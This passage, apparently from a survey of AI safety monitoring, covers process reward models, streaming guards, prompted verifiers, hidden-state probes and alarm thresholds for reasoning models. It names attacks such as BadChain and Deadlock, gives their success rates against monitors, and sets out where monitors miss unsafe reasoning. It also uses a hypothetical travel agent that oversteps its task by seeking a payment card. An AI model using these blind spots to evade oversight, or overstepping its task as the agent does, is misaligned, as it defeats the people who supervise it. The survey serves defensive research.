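Process reward models come from mathematics, where a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compares two ways of training a model to judge solutions. Process supervision uses labels for the correctness of individual steps, while outcome supervision uses only a label for the final answer, so a solution with faulty steps still counts as good if its answer is right.

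For process supervision, people labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unpromising. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mainly chose solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because these were certain to contain a mistake the model had missed.

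Training used only the labels up to the first incorrect step. This suits a monitor, whose task is to find that step, but scores for later steps have no defined meaning.

Lightman and colleagues ranked solutions by multiplying the probabilities that their steps were correct. A solution whose four steps score 0.98, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.90 scores about 0.17. Choosing the highest-ranked of many solutions gave a correct answer to 78.2% of 500 test problems, and process supervision beat both outcome supervision and a majority vote among the solutions.

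The product is a poor alarm signal for long reasoning. A chain of 200 steps, each scoring 0.99, has a product of only 0.13, although no single step looks suspicious. A monitor should use the individual scores, which identify the third step in the four-step example.

A step's individual score can be misleading when the step depends on something much earlier. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes a logic puzzle in which the reasoning model makes an assumption at step 66 and contradicts it at step 90. A process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, missed the contradiction and flagged step 112, where the reasoning model correctly abandoned the assumption.

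ARBOR handles such cases by recording what the reasoning has established. A language model converts each step into an operation, such as deriving a result, making an assumption or closing a branch. Ordinary software then applies the operation to a tree of intermediate results and checks whether the earlier results permit the new one.

On long reasoning chains from logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning tasks, annotators confirmed 78% of the steps that ARBOR flagged as unsupported deductions, but only 9% of those flagged by the process reward model. The reward model also found only 9% of all the confirmed errors, though it was trained for mathematics and the comparison included other kinds of task. ARBOR needs a formal description of each task and a way to compute which deductions are valid. Nobody has these for a request such as "sort out my travel".

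Training a model against a process reward model can also make the reward model a worse monitor. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models optimised against such scores can exploit systematic errors in the scorer without reasoning any better. If a developer uses the same process reward model for training and monitoring, the trained model may therefore have already learned to exploit the monitor's errors.

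### Guard models that label a growing prefix

A guard model reads the user's request and labels a piece of text as safe or unsafe. To monitor generation, it labels a prefix, meaning everything the model has written so far, and repeats this as the prefix grows. For a request x and steps y₁ to yᵢ, it raises an alarm when

P(unsafe | x, y₁, …, yᵢ) ≥ η,

where η is the threshold.

Many guards are language models that write out their label, which makes repeated checks expensive. Suppose such a guard checks a chain of 3,200 tokens after every 32 tokens and rereads the whole prefix each time. It makes 100 calls and processes 161,600 tokens. A streaming guard avoids this by adding a small classifier to its own hidden states. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), the probability after token t is

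pₜ = softmax(W hₜ + b)_unsafe,

where hₜ is the guard's final-layer hidden state and W and b are learned. Because hₜ depends only on the text up to token t, a single pass through the chain gives a verdict for every prefix. These are the guard's hidden states, so the method doesn't require access to those of the monitored model.

The harder problem is obtaining labels for unfinished text, since most safety datasets label only complete replies. *Kelp* (2025) points out that a guard trained to be right at the last token tends to flag unsafe text late, and that its training does not discourage false alarms at earlier tokens, even though one is enough to stop the reply.

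The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a way to find the token where an unsafe reply becomes unsafe. Several language models continue the reply from each prefix, and a guard model labels the completed replies. The first test flags the prefix if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial. Another model then judges the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The prefix's last token counts as the onset only if both tests flag the prefix. Without the second test, a harmless opening could be labeled unsafe just because the models that continued it tend to write harmful text.

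*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to forecast how harmful the likely continuations are. The guard can therefore intervene before the model writes anything harmful, and it caught more unsafe replies in time than a comparable guard trained on onset labels. However, a prefix can trigger an alarm because of text that the model has not written and might never write. That is acceptable if the alarm triggers a brief safety reminder, but harder to justify if it ends the task.

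Streaming guards locate unsafe content less precisely in reasoning than in answers. The Qwen team asked annotators to mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers and in 569 samples that also contained reasoning. On answers, the guard's first flag fell in the marked sentence about 86% of the time. With reasoning included, the guard detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens, which usually cover several sentences, only about 66.8% of the time. The difficulty is mainly timing. When the team scored verdicts on whole samples with reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter streaming guard reached an F1 of 85.4%, slightly above the 84.0% of the version that reads the complete text and writes a label.

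Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, check once per sentence, on the grounds that single tokens carry too little meaning. They trained their guard on complete conversations and on prefixes, with extra prefixes from around the point where harm first appears. Their own benchmark, StreamSafe, contains reasoning followed by an answer. These are the results for six of the models tested:

| Model | Unsafe cases flagged within 2 sentences (%) | Within 6 sentences (%) | Safe cases flagged at any point (%) |
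|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 89.8 | 99.8 | about 4.8 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 74.8 | 87.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, writes labels | 52.0 | 95.4 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, streaming | 36.9 | 90.9 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 31.1 | 88.8 | 7.4 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash, prompted | 19.5 | 77.0 | 9.8 |

The 4.8% for SentGuard follows from its reported average of 7.41% over five benchmarks. Its average rate of detection within two sentences, over the same benchmarks, is 90.5%. Much of this speed comes from training on prefixes, since a version trained only on complete conversations flagged 66.9% of unsafe StreamSafe cases within two sentences.

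SentGuard has an advantage on StreamSafe because its training data come from the same collection. The benchmark also counts sentences from the start of the text, so a guard that waits for harm in the fifth sentence scores worse than one that reacts to the tone of the first. The texts are also short. On unsafe cases, SentGuard stopped after reading about 9% of the text, which saved an average of 164 tokens and implies a typical length of around 180. The results are therefore good evidence of early detection when harm begins almost at once, but provide little about drift that starts after several thousand acceptable tokens.

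Sentence-level checks add little delay if they run while the model is writing. Yu and colleagues hold back each sentence until the guard has approved it, while the model writes the next one. In simulations of 16-sentence replies with 36 milliseconds per check, pausing for every check added 576 milliseconds to each reply. Running the checks during generation added 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second.

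A guard model may correctly flag a reasoning trace but fail to identify the unsafe passage. When Wu and colleagues asked guard models to identify the passage that justified their verdict, the best model achieved a token-level F1 of only 14.88%. This hardly matters for a controller that only stops the model, but a controller that deletes the faulty step needs another way to locate it, such as checking the prefix after every step and recording when the verdict changes.

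### A prompted verifier: the Reasoning Safety Monitor

A general language model can serve as a monitor without further training if its instructions define what to look for. Wang and colleagues call their version the Reasoning Safety Monitor. It rests on three properties that a sound chain of thought should have:

- Task fidelity: the reasoning respects the intent and conditions of the question.
- Inferential validity: every step follows from the question and the earlier steps.
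- Process integrity: the reasoning advances toward a solution without looping, wandering off or skipping necessary work.

The six error types are ways of violating these properties. A sales problem illustrates them. Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The correct total is 48 + 24 = 72.

| Error type | Property violated | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Task fidelity | Takes "half as many" to mean twice as many, and gets 48 + 96 = 144 |
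| Logical fallacy | Inferential validity | Finds 24 for May, then argues that the total must halve too, and answers 24 |
| Calculation error | Inferential validity | 48 + 24 = 62 |
| Reasoning loop | Process integrity | Checks again and again that half of 48 is 24 and twice 24 is 48 |
| Goal deviation | Process integrity | Finds 24 for May, then moves on to the history of the paper clip |
| Premature conclusion | Process integrity | Answers 96 without any reasoning |

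Misinterpretation and goal deviation can look alike, but a model usually misinterprets a task at the start, whereas goal deviation begins after it has understood the question. Goal deviation is therefore closer to unsafe drift.

To find out whether these errors occur in practice, the researchers assembled 2,429 faulty reasoning chains, 1,069 from two public datasets of ordinary model mistakes and 1,360 from four kinds of attack. Three doctoral students marked the first faulty step in each chain and assigned it a type, and none of them ever used the "other" option. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.89 for the step and 0.86 for the type.

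Ordinary mistakes were mostly logical fallacies and calculation errors, while each attack produced its own pattern of errors. Planting a wrong answer in the prompt led to premature conclusions in 67.0% of chains. OverThink, which adds misleading background material to make the model reason at length, caused misinterpretation in 76.5%. Deadlock, which uses a crafted input to trap the model in repetition, caused loops in 56.2%. A sudden rise in one type of error could therefore help an operator identify an attack.

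#### What the verifier reads and ignores

The verifier reads each step, which ends at a blank line or the 512-token limit, together with the problem and all earlier steps. This context is necessary because a passage on the history of the paper clip is a deviation only relative to the question about sales. The verifier's input therefore grows with each step, and the total computation rises roughly with the square of the chain's length, as it does for a guard that rereads every prefix.

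The verifier is instructed to judge only the newest step, which prevents repeated alarms about the same mistake. But if it passes a faulty step, it will not judge that step again, although it may flag a later step that builds on it.

The verifier is also instructed not to flag speculation, hypotheses or questions unless the model presents them as definite conclusions. "Could May's sales be 96?" should pass, but "May's sales were 96" should not. Without this rule, a verifier might flag much of the trial and error that makes long reasoning useful. But the rule may delay alarms about drift. In the train example, the verifier could accept "Might the traveller want a seat?" as speculation, and the monitor would then raise no alarm until the agent decided to look for a payment card.

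#### How well it finds the first faulty step

The monitor's 92% score for locating the first faulty step comes from a run on 600 of the annotated chains, with Gemini-3-Flash as the verifier. The best of the other detectors, the same Qwen process reward model as in the ARBOR comparison, scored 74.33%. The gap was widest for premature conclusions, where the monitor scored 94% and the reward model 46%, because a process reward model has little to score when the reasoning is missing. The monitor was weakest on logical fallacies, scoring 77% against the reward model's 58%. Detecting them requires judging whether an argument is valid, even when each sentence sounds plausible.

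The category figures need some caution because each overall result is essentially the plain average of the six category results, as if every category had 100 chains. But the researchers say they drew 100 chains from each source, and the sources contain very uneven mixtures of errors.

The same reward model found 74.33% of first errors here, but annotators confirmed only 9% of its flags in the ARBOR study. The tasks were different. Many of the 600 chains here came from attacks that produce conspicuous errors, and the reward model had to find only the first error in each. In ARBOR, it had to pick out unsupported deductions from traces with many provisional assumptions and reversals, which is closer to what a monitor of modern reasoning models would face.

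Wang and colleagues also removed the six definitions from the instructions and asked only whether a step contained an error:

| Verifier model | With definitions (%) | Without definitions (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.00 | 59.33 | 32.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.00 | 54.83 | 26.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.67 | 73.00 | 16.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 90.33 | 88.83 | 1.50 |

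Without the definitions, three of the four verifiers did worse than the process reward model. The definitions hardly mattered for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, where the difference was nine chains out of 600. Some of the benefit may come from matching the benchmark, because the annotators used the same definitions to decide what counted as an error. A verifier without them might reasonably place a chain's first error somewhere else.

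All 600 chains were known to contain an error, so the test did not penalise a detector for flagging good reasoning. A detector that flags nearly everything will therefore do well whenever the error comes early. The factual-consistency checker found 98% of loops and 84% of premature conclusions, but it also flagged 84.46% of the correct chains in ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions.

On correct chains, the monitor's false-positive rate was 2.07% for ProcessBench and 5.75% for BIG-Bench Mistake, which contains logic and arithmetic problems. The process reward model's rates were 3.63% and 41.09%. The monitor's advantage therefore does not come from flagging more. Both versions of the instructions included the rule on speculation, so it is unknown how much that rule contributes.

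#### What halting achieves

In a test with 200 grade-school mathematics questions, the BadChain attack succeeded 89.0% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2 without a monitor and 0.5% with the monitor. Against Qwen3-30B, the rate fell from 82.0% to zero. The process reward model left BadChain's success rate above 70% on both models.

An attack counts as successful if the model gives an incorrect final answer, so it counts as failed when the model is halted and gives no answer. The drop to 0.5% shows that the monitor almost always prevented the wrong answer, but it doesn't mean that 99.5% of users received the right one. For that, the system would have to repair the reasoning and let the model finish, which the study did not test.

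Halting is a more complete defense against attacks that aim to waste computation. Under the Deadlock attack, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote an average of 8,192 tokens without a monitor and 52 with one. The operator avoids most of the wasted computation, but the user still gets no answer.

Without an attack, the monitor had little effect on accuracy. GPT-4o stayed at 91.60% on grade-school mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 76.20% to 78.00% on the same test and fell from 85.00% to 82.33% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Stopping a model can't turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the rise probably reflects variation between runs, and part of the fall may too.

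Other verifiers also depend on what their developers define as an error. *TraceGuard* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to check whether earlier steps support each claim. The model may accept an endless loop because every repetition is logically valid. The Reasoning Safety Monitor found 97% of loops because its instructions list them as a separate error.

### Training the model to emit readable signals

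The scorers above have to interpret whatever the model writes. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) instead train the model to mark important points in its reasoning with short, fixed cues. An answer cue introduces the model's current best answer, a continue cue indicates that more reasoning follows, and a stop cue indicates the end of the reasoning. Simple software can find these cues, and a controller can insert a continue or stop cue to influence what the model does next.

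The researchers built the training data from ordinary reasoning traces:

1. Cut the trace off after each step and make the model answer immediately.
2. Compare this working answer with the previous one.
3. If it has changed, insert it into the trace after an answer cue, followed by a continue or stop cue.
4. Fine-tune the model on the resulting traces, including those that end in a wrong answer.

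Neither prompting alone nor reinforcement learning produced the behaviour. Fine-tuning did not reduce performance on any of the three tasks tested. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose from 62.5% to 69.2%, and the success rate in a text-based cooking game rose from 53.3% to 56.7%.

The cues were less reliable as controls. On AIME problems, Qwen3-8B always stopped after a forced stop cue but resumed reasoning only 30.9% of the time after a forced continue cue. In the cooking game, it stopped after 55% of forced stop cues and continued after 84% of forced continue cues. To stop the model, a controller should therefore end generation directly.

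Cui and colleagues used the cues to save computation. They trained a separate model to decide, at each answer cue, whether further reasoning was worthwhile. The most informative version received only the sequence of working answers and the number of lines between them, and it eliminated up to half of the wasted tokens on AIME problems. A version given the full reasoning learned to predict where the reasoning model would stop anyway, and was much worse at recognising hopeless attempts. A monitor that ran after every reasoning step failed to learn a useful policy.

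The safety test used Hazardworld, a grid in which an agent collects objects while obeying an instruction such as keeping at least one block away from lava. A run fails if the agent violates the instruction too many times. A language model trained to classify the agent's reasoning as leading to safe or unsafe actions did poorly. Its final F1 was 60% with cues and 48% without, and both scores fluctuated widely during training.

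The researchers then replaced the classifier with rules derived from the outcomes of earlier actions. These rules had an F1 of 99.54%. As the agent reasoned, the monitor checked each proposed action and stored the latest safe one. If the agent settled on an unsafe action, the monitor substituted the stored action or, if there was none, made the agent do nothing. It found a safe alternative in more than 80% of the traces that ended unsafely, and the success rate rose from 46% to 96%. With the cues alone, the success rate stayed at 46%.

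The nearly perfect rules deserve most of the credit, and such rules are feasible in a small grid but not for most real tasks. The main results don't include a comparison in which the same rules only block unsafe final actions and make the agent wait, so it is unclear how much the cues contribute to the 50-point gain. The cues' distinctive benefit is that they preserve usable alternatives from reasoning that ends badly.

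In the train example, an answer cue might show that the working answer had changed from "the 8:10" to "buy a seat on the 8:10", which would be easier to check than a paragraph of reasoning. This works because the answer is short and shows the problem. Cues would help less with a long report or a large code change, and Cui and colleagues tested mainly tasks with brief answers. They also describe the cues as learned tendencies that do not guarantee behaviour, so the absence of a cue doesn't prove that the model's plan is unchanged.

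## Predicting unsafe outcomes from hidden states

A monitor that can read the model's hidden states can try to predict from them whether the answer will be unsafe, without having to rely on the text of the reasoning steps. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states whose outcomes are known. A probe learns which differences between states are associated with unsafe outcomes, whereas distance methods measure how unusual a state is.

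### A linear probe and its labels

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state h by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(unsafe | h) = σ(wᵀh + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to fit the labels. Here is an invented example with three coordinates, w = (0.8, 0.5, −1.2) and b = −0.3:

| State | Coordinates | wᵀh + b | Probability of an unsafe answer |
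|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B | (3, 0, −0.5) | 2.7 | 0.94 |
| C | (3, 2.4, 0.5) | 2.7 | 0.94 |

A linear probe measures movement in one direction only. C is further from B than A is, but B and C get the same score because the changes in the second and third coordinates cancel out.

An unfinished chain has no outcome yet, so Chan and colleagues create one:

1. Give the model a harmful prompt and let it write a full chain of thought, up to a token limit.
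2. Cut the chain after each sentence.
3. Make the model answer immediately from each cut.
4. Label each answer safe or unsafe with the evaluator supplied by the benchmark.
5. Pair the label with the hidden state at the end of the partial chain.

For 313 prompts from the StrongReject benchmark, this gave 10,263 examples with a limit of 500 tokens and 74,926 with a limit of 4,000. Labelling long chains takes a lot of computation because each example requires another answer and judgment.

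The label records how the model would answer if it stopped reasoning at that point. It does not mean that the latest sentence is harmful, since a chain full of dangerous detail can still end in a refusal. The probe's score may therefore rise at a different point from where the unsafe drift begins, so a controller can't simply use the first alarm as its rollback target.

The training examples also affect what the probe measures. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal, using refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to harmless ones. It reached over 95% accuracy with 256 examples. But every refusal in the training set followed a harmful request, so a high score from the probe could mean that the model will refuse or only that the request is harmful. Chan and colleagues used only harmful prompts, so their probe had to distinguish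 refusal from compliance.

### Prediction from partial chains

Chan and colleagues tested five open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had fine-tuned all five for reasoning without further safety training, and they often complied with harmful requests. The probe read hidden states compressed to 50 dimensions. These are the F1 scores for s1.1-7B with complete chains of up to 500 tokens:

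| Monitor | StrongReject (%) | SORRY-Bench (%) | HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| Benchmark's harmfulness classifier, on the reasoning text | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted with the text | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on the text | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| Random guess | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |

F1 here measures how well a monitor finds the safe answers, which were the minority, so it does not give the share of unsafe answers caught.

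The probe also had the best F1 on the other four models, but its lead was less clear on the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every threshold. On that measure, a harmfulness classifier applied to each paragraph scored 61.1% to the probe's 54.2% on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and the two were about level on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and s1.1-14B. Part of the probe's F1 advantage on those three models may therefore come from a better-placed threshold.

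Seven computer science students attempted the same task on 60 chains. Those who first received 100 labelled examples averaged an F1 of 52%, and those who received none averaged 57%. A probe trained on the same 100 examples beat both groups, as well as GPT-4.1 with the examples in its prompt. The students said the chains rarely made the answer clear, and some relied on length or on words such as "illegal". Sixty chains are too few to rank the weaker monitors, but the result suggests that the hidden states held information that was hard to get from the text.

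Chan and colleagues tested early prediction by giving the probe only the beginning of a chain and comparing its prediction with the answer after the full chain. With s1.1-7B and a limit of 4,000 tokens, F1 rose steadily from about 50% before any reasoning to between 75% and 80% at the end. They conclude that reliable prediction takes about half the chain. Linear interpolation between those figures puts F1 at around 64% at that point, which might justify a closer check but is hardly enough to justify ending the task.

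The probe started at 50% from the prompt alone. A random guess scored 27% on the shorter chains. If guessing does about as well on the longer ones, nearly half of the probe's final advantage over guessing was available before the model began reasoning. Some of the apparent early detection of drift reflects which requests the model tends to fulfil.

Yin and colleagues found that in several poorly aligned models, including the two R1-distilled ones from Chan and colleagues' study, the refusal score rose during the reasoning, levelled off, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning. A monitor reading the score halfway would have predicted a refusal and missed the fall. Given how they trained their probe, the plateau may show only that the model detected a harmful request. However, when they cut the reasoning short, the fall was smaller and the model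 refused more often, so the later reasoning did seem to affect the outcome. A monitor should therefore take another reading after the closing marker and before the answer begins.

### Reading the probe at every token

A probe read at every token produces a curve, called a probe trajectory. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, studied such curves in seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their probe is not linear. At every second layer from a chosen depth upward, a small neural network φ turns each token's hidden state into a list of features, and the probe keeps the highest value of each feature so far:

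u_t = max(φ(h₁), …, φ(h_t)), s_t = wᵀu_t + b.

A learned combination of the layers' scores gives the probability at token t.

Suppose two features have weights 2 and −1, and b = 0. If their values at three successive tokens are (0.1, 0.2), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.9), the running maxima are (0.1, 0.2), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.9), and the scores are 0, 1.3 and 0.7. The score can fall even though the maxima never do, because a feature with a negative weight lowers the score when it reaches a new high.

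Without pooling of this kind, the readings were erratic: the probability from a probe that read only the current token changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, this probe's average AUROC was 72.0%, against 91.3% for the same type of probe applied to the average hidden state and 92.5% for the running maximum. An earlier version of the study reported near-chance results for averaging because of a rounding error. Neighbouring values in the number format were at least 8 apart, but the classification depended on a difference of around 1. The affected probe's scores contain squared Mahalanobis distances, so other monitors based on Mahalanobis distance can fail in the same way.

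The researchers then trained a second classifier, a random forest, on six groups of features of the curve:

- summary values such as the mean, maximum, variance and last reading
- the trend, including the largest fall from a peak
- the averages of the first, middle and last thirds, and the changes between them
- jumps where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins
- the number of peaks and the time spent at high probabilities
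- the position of the highest reading, and the ratio of reasoning values to prompt values

They compared this classifier with the probe's final reading in 112 combinations of model, training set and test set:

| AUROC of the final reading | Combinations | Average change with the curve (points) | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 34 | +21.7 | 30 | 0 |
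| 70% to 80% | 29 | +6.8 | 22 | 0 |
| 80% or more | 49 | 0.0 | 17 | 14 |

The curve helps most when the probe is poor, usually because the test data differ from its training data. The shape of the curve explains only part of these gains, because the random forest learned from the monitored model's actual behaviour, whereas the probe learned from texts already labelled for harmfulness. On the Aegis dataset, the final reading for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 30.7%, well below chance. Reversing it would give 69.3%, and the curve reached 80.2%, so more than three quarters of the gain could come from learning to reverse the reading. For Gemma-4-31B, reversal would give only 53.8%, against 83.5% for the curve, so the curve must carry more information than the final reading.

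For harmfulness, two of the six feature groups gave nearly all the benefit, and the most useful features included the last reading and its ratio to the maximum. This suggests that a simpler monitor could track how far the score has fallen from its peak. Prediction improved gradually with more of the chain, as Chan and colleagues also found.

The high averages do not hold when the reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful, which is when hidden-state monitoring is most needed. With thresholds that flagged 5% of safe answers, the final reading caught 38.4% of 508 such cases and the curve caught 42.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. WildGuardTest also includes harmless prompts, and a probe can separate many of those from harmful ones without predicting what the model will do.

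### SafeCompass: choosing when to steer

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCompass*, use hidden states to decide when to insert a safety reminder into the reasoning. Inserting one at a fixed point causes needless refusals of harmless requests, and the same point works against some attacks but not others. SafeCompass checks the model at various points in the chain:

1. Make two copies of the prompt and the reasoning so far.
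2. Add a short safety-related text to one copy and neutral text of the same length to the other.
3. Run both copies and subtract the neutral copy's hidden state, at the last token of the top layer, from the safety copy's.
4. Calculate the safety score, which is the cosine similarity between this difference and the model's current hidden state (1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles).
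5. If the score is below a threshold, insert a reminder to assess the ethical implications, and let the model continue.

The neutral copy controls for the effect of adding text. The method doesn't need labelled outcomes to train a classifier, and it recalculates the direction at each check, whereas TrajGuard uses fixed reference regions. However, each check requires running two extra branches.

In one example, an attacker hides a request for hacking instructions in a programming task. The model's reasoning describes the topic as sensitive but treats the task as only improving some print statements. After the reminder, the reasoning identifies the purpose of the task, and the model refuses.

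SafeCompass had the lowest attack success rate of the defences compared, and a summary of *SafeCompass* for general readers reports ten times fewer successful attacks in the best case. The researchers describe the increase in needless refusals as negligible and attribute this to intervening in only 18.54% of cases. If those cases were benign queries, nearly one in five benign queries triggered a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues also inserted reminders when the score was above the threshold and found no significant improvement in safety. This is good evidence that the score helps to choose when to intervene, which is more useful for a controller than separating jailbreaks from benign prompts.

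### Does a predictive probe find the cause?

A probe can predict an outcome from a feature that correlates with it but doesn't cause it. Suppose the average hidden states before safe and unsafe answers differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, and that within each group the first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second 0.25. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the best linear separator under standard assumptions divides each difference by its variance, giving weights of 0.25 and 4. It weights the second coordinate sixteen times as heavily because it is less noisy, but the model's behaviour might depend entirely on the first.

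Researchers test whether a probe's direction has a causal role by steering the model, which means shifting its hidden state along that direction, and observing whether its behaviour changes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between the one that best separates the two classes and the difference between the class averages. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction had the same effect on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for detection was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

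A probe's accuracy does not show how pushing along its direction will change a model's behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports two probes with almost equal accuracy, one for eagerness to use tools and one for calibrating risk. Pushing along the tool-use direction increased the intended behaviour, while pushing along the risk direction only suppressed behaviour. The two vectors were also nearly the same length, so neither accuracy nor the size of the push explains the difference.

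Statistical significance is even weaker evidence that a probe has found what drives a model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examines probes for capitulation, in which a model flips its answer. Removing a direction with a validation score of 0.632, well above chance, changed nothing, and neither did removing one that scored 0.710. Removing one that scored 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a general cut-off, but a probe that barely beats chance is a poor guide to causes.

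A probe can be useful even if it can't be used to steer the model. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted whether an answer would be correct before the model gave it, but steering along directions chosen in seven different ways produced no consistent improvement in small tests. Such a probe can still raise an alarm as long as the correlation holds, but a controller can't use it to work out how to repair the reasoning.

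Some methods use probes for control as well as detection. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to directions that strongly affect later computation. This substantially improved steering and lowered median detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Yin and colleagues used their probe to find attention heads that lowered the refusal score, then disabled 3% of the heads, which cut attack success to below 10% in poorly aligned models. This result is evidence that those heads contribute to attack success, which the probe's accuracy alone could not show.

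### New topics, new models and access

A probe that relies on a correlate of unsafe outcomes can fail when the topic changes. For Qwen3-14B, a probe trained on WildGuardMix had an AUROC of 95.9% on the WildGuardMix test set and 72.6% on Aegis. Using the curve raised the Aegis result to 81.0%, and retraining only the curve classifier on Aegis raised it to 89.4%. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that a few thousand labelled trajectories gave most of the benefit, so it is possible to adapt to a new topic without retraining the whole probe.

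Going from detecting harmful content to detecting unassigned work is a larger change. Chan and colleagues tested only refusal of harmful requests, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested harmfulness and mathematical errors. None of these results suggests that a probe would react when the travel agent starts looking for a payment card. The probe would need training examples in which agents go beyond their assigned tasks.

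A probe's weights, like a reference cloud, don't carry over directly to a new model. Sadeghi and Becker moved probes between three model families by running both models on the same neutral text and fitting a linear map between their hidden states. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target's own probe scores 0.90, or 0.40 above chance, a transferred probe that keeps 85% of that margin scores 0.84. A transferred probe could serve as a temporary monitor after a model update, but they tested truthfulness and sentiment, not unsafe reasoning.

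Even a transferred probe needs access to the new model's hidden states, which a customer who receives only text does not have. The customer could run the text through an open model and probe that model instead, much as a streaming guard does, but this loses any information that the original model's hidden states held beyond the text. A provider could share the probe's scores with an auditor without releasing the weights, though the auditor would have to trust the scores or have some way to check them.

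### What an alarm leaves unexplained

A probe returns only a score, such as 0.94, from which a reviewer cannot tell which passage caused it, what kind of harm to expect or whether it reflects the model's plan or just the topic. The Reasoning Safety Monitor instead returns an error type and a quotation that the reviewer can check. If a probe uses a running maximum, the reviewer can narrow the search by tracing which tokens set the highest feature values, but the features have no names, so the reviewer still cannot tell why the probe raised the alarm.

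Reading the chain of thought may not settle whether an alarm is correct. The students in Chan and colleagues' study predicted outcomes less well than the probe did, so a reviewer who dismisses an alarm because the text looks harmless may be overruling the better predictor. This problem is worst when the reasoning looks safe but the answer would be harmful, because the reviewer then finds nothing in the text to confirm the alarm.

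For a model that only writes answers, the controller can use the labelling procedure as a more direct check. It can pause the chain, have the model answer several times from that point without showing the answers to the user, and judge the results. If eight of ten answers are harmful, the reviewer can examine the answers themselves, not just a score. This takes more time and computation than the probe, so it makes sense only after an alarm. For an agent, the trial runs would also need simulated tools, because with real ones the check itself could make the purchase.

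## Deciding when a score should raise an alarm

Probes, guard models and distance measures all return numbers, and a monitor needs a rule for when a series of these numbers should raise an alarm. The same rules apply to forecasts, such as the predictions of agents' violations in *SafetyDrift* (2026). The simplest rule is to raise an alarm at the first step whose score exceeds a fixed threshold.

### How false alarms accumulate

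Suppose a threshold wrongly flags 1% of acceptable steps, and the errors at different steps are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a chain of 40 acceptable steps is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33.

One false alarm is enough to stop the model. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 1% per chain, the threshold could flag only about one acceptable step in 4,000. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) also warns that repeated false alarms make users less willing to respond to later warnings.

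Setting a threshold gets harder as the text gets longer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks, using thresholds set on short prompts. One probe smoothed its token scores and took the highest value. It wrongly flagged 1.0% of ordinary short prompts, but 13.6% of harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Another probe averaged over the entire prompt and flagged only 0.5% of the long harmless prompts, but it missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts because a few harmful tokens barely change the average. Although the study tested prompts, the same tradeoff applies to a long chain of thought, where taking the highest score creates more chances for a false alarm and averaging dilutes the signal.

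### Requiring consecutive flags

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several flags in a row. A chain of 40 steps has 39 pairs of neighbouring steps. If errors are independent, the chance that both steps in a given pair are wrongly flagged is 0.01², so the risk for the whole chain is about

39 × 0.01² = 0.0039, or 0.4%.

In practice, errors tend to cluster. A model that explains at length why it will not describe a poison may produce several high scores in succession. Suppose that the threshold still flags 1% of acceptable steps, but that after one false flag the next step has a 50% chance of another. The risk per chain then changes as follows:

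| Errors | Alarm after one flag | Alarm after two consecutive flags |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33% | 0.4% |
| Clustered | 19% | 10% |

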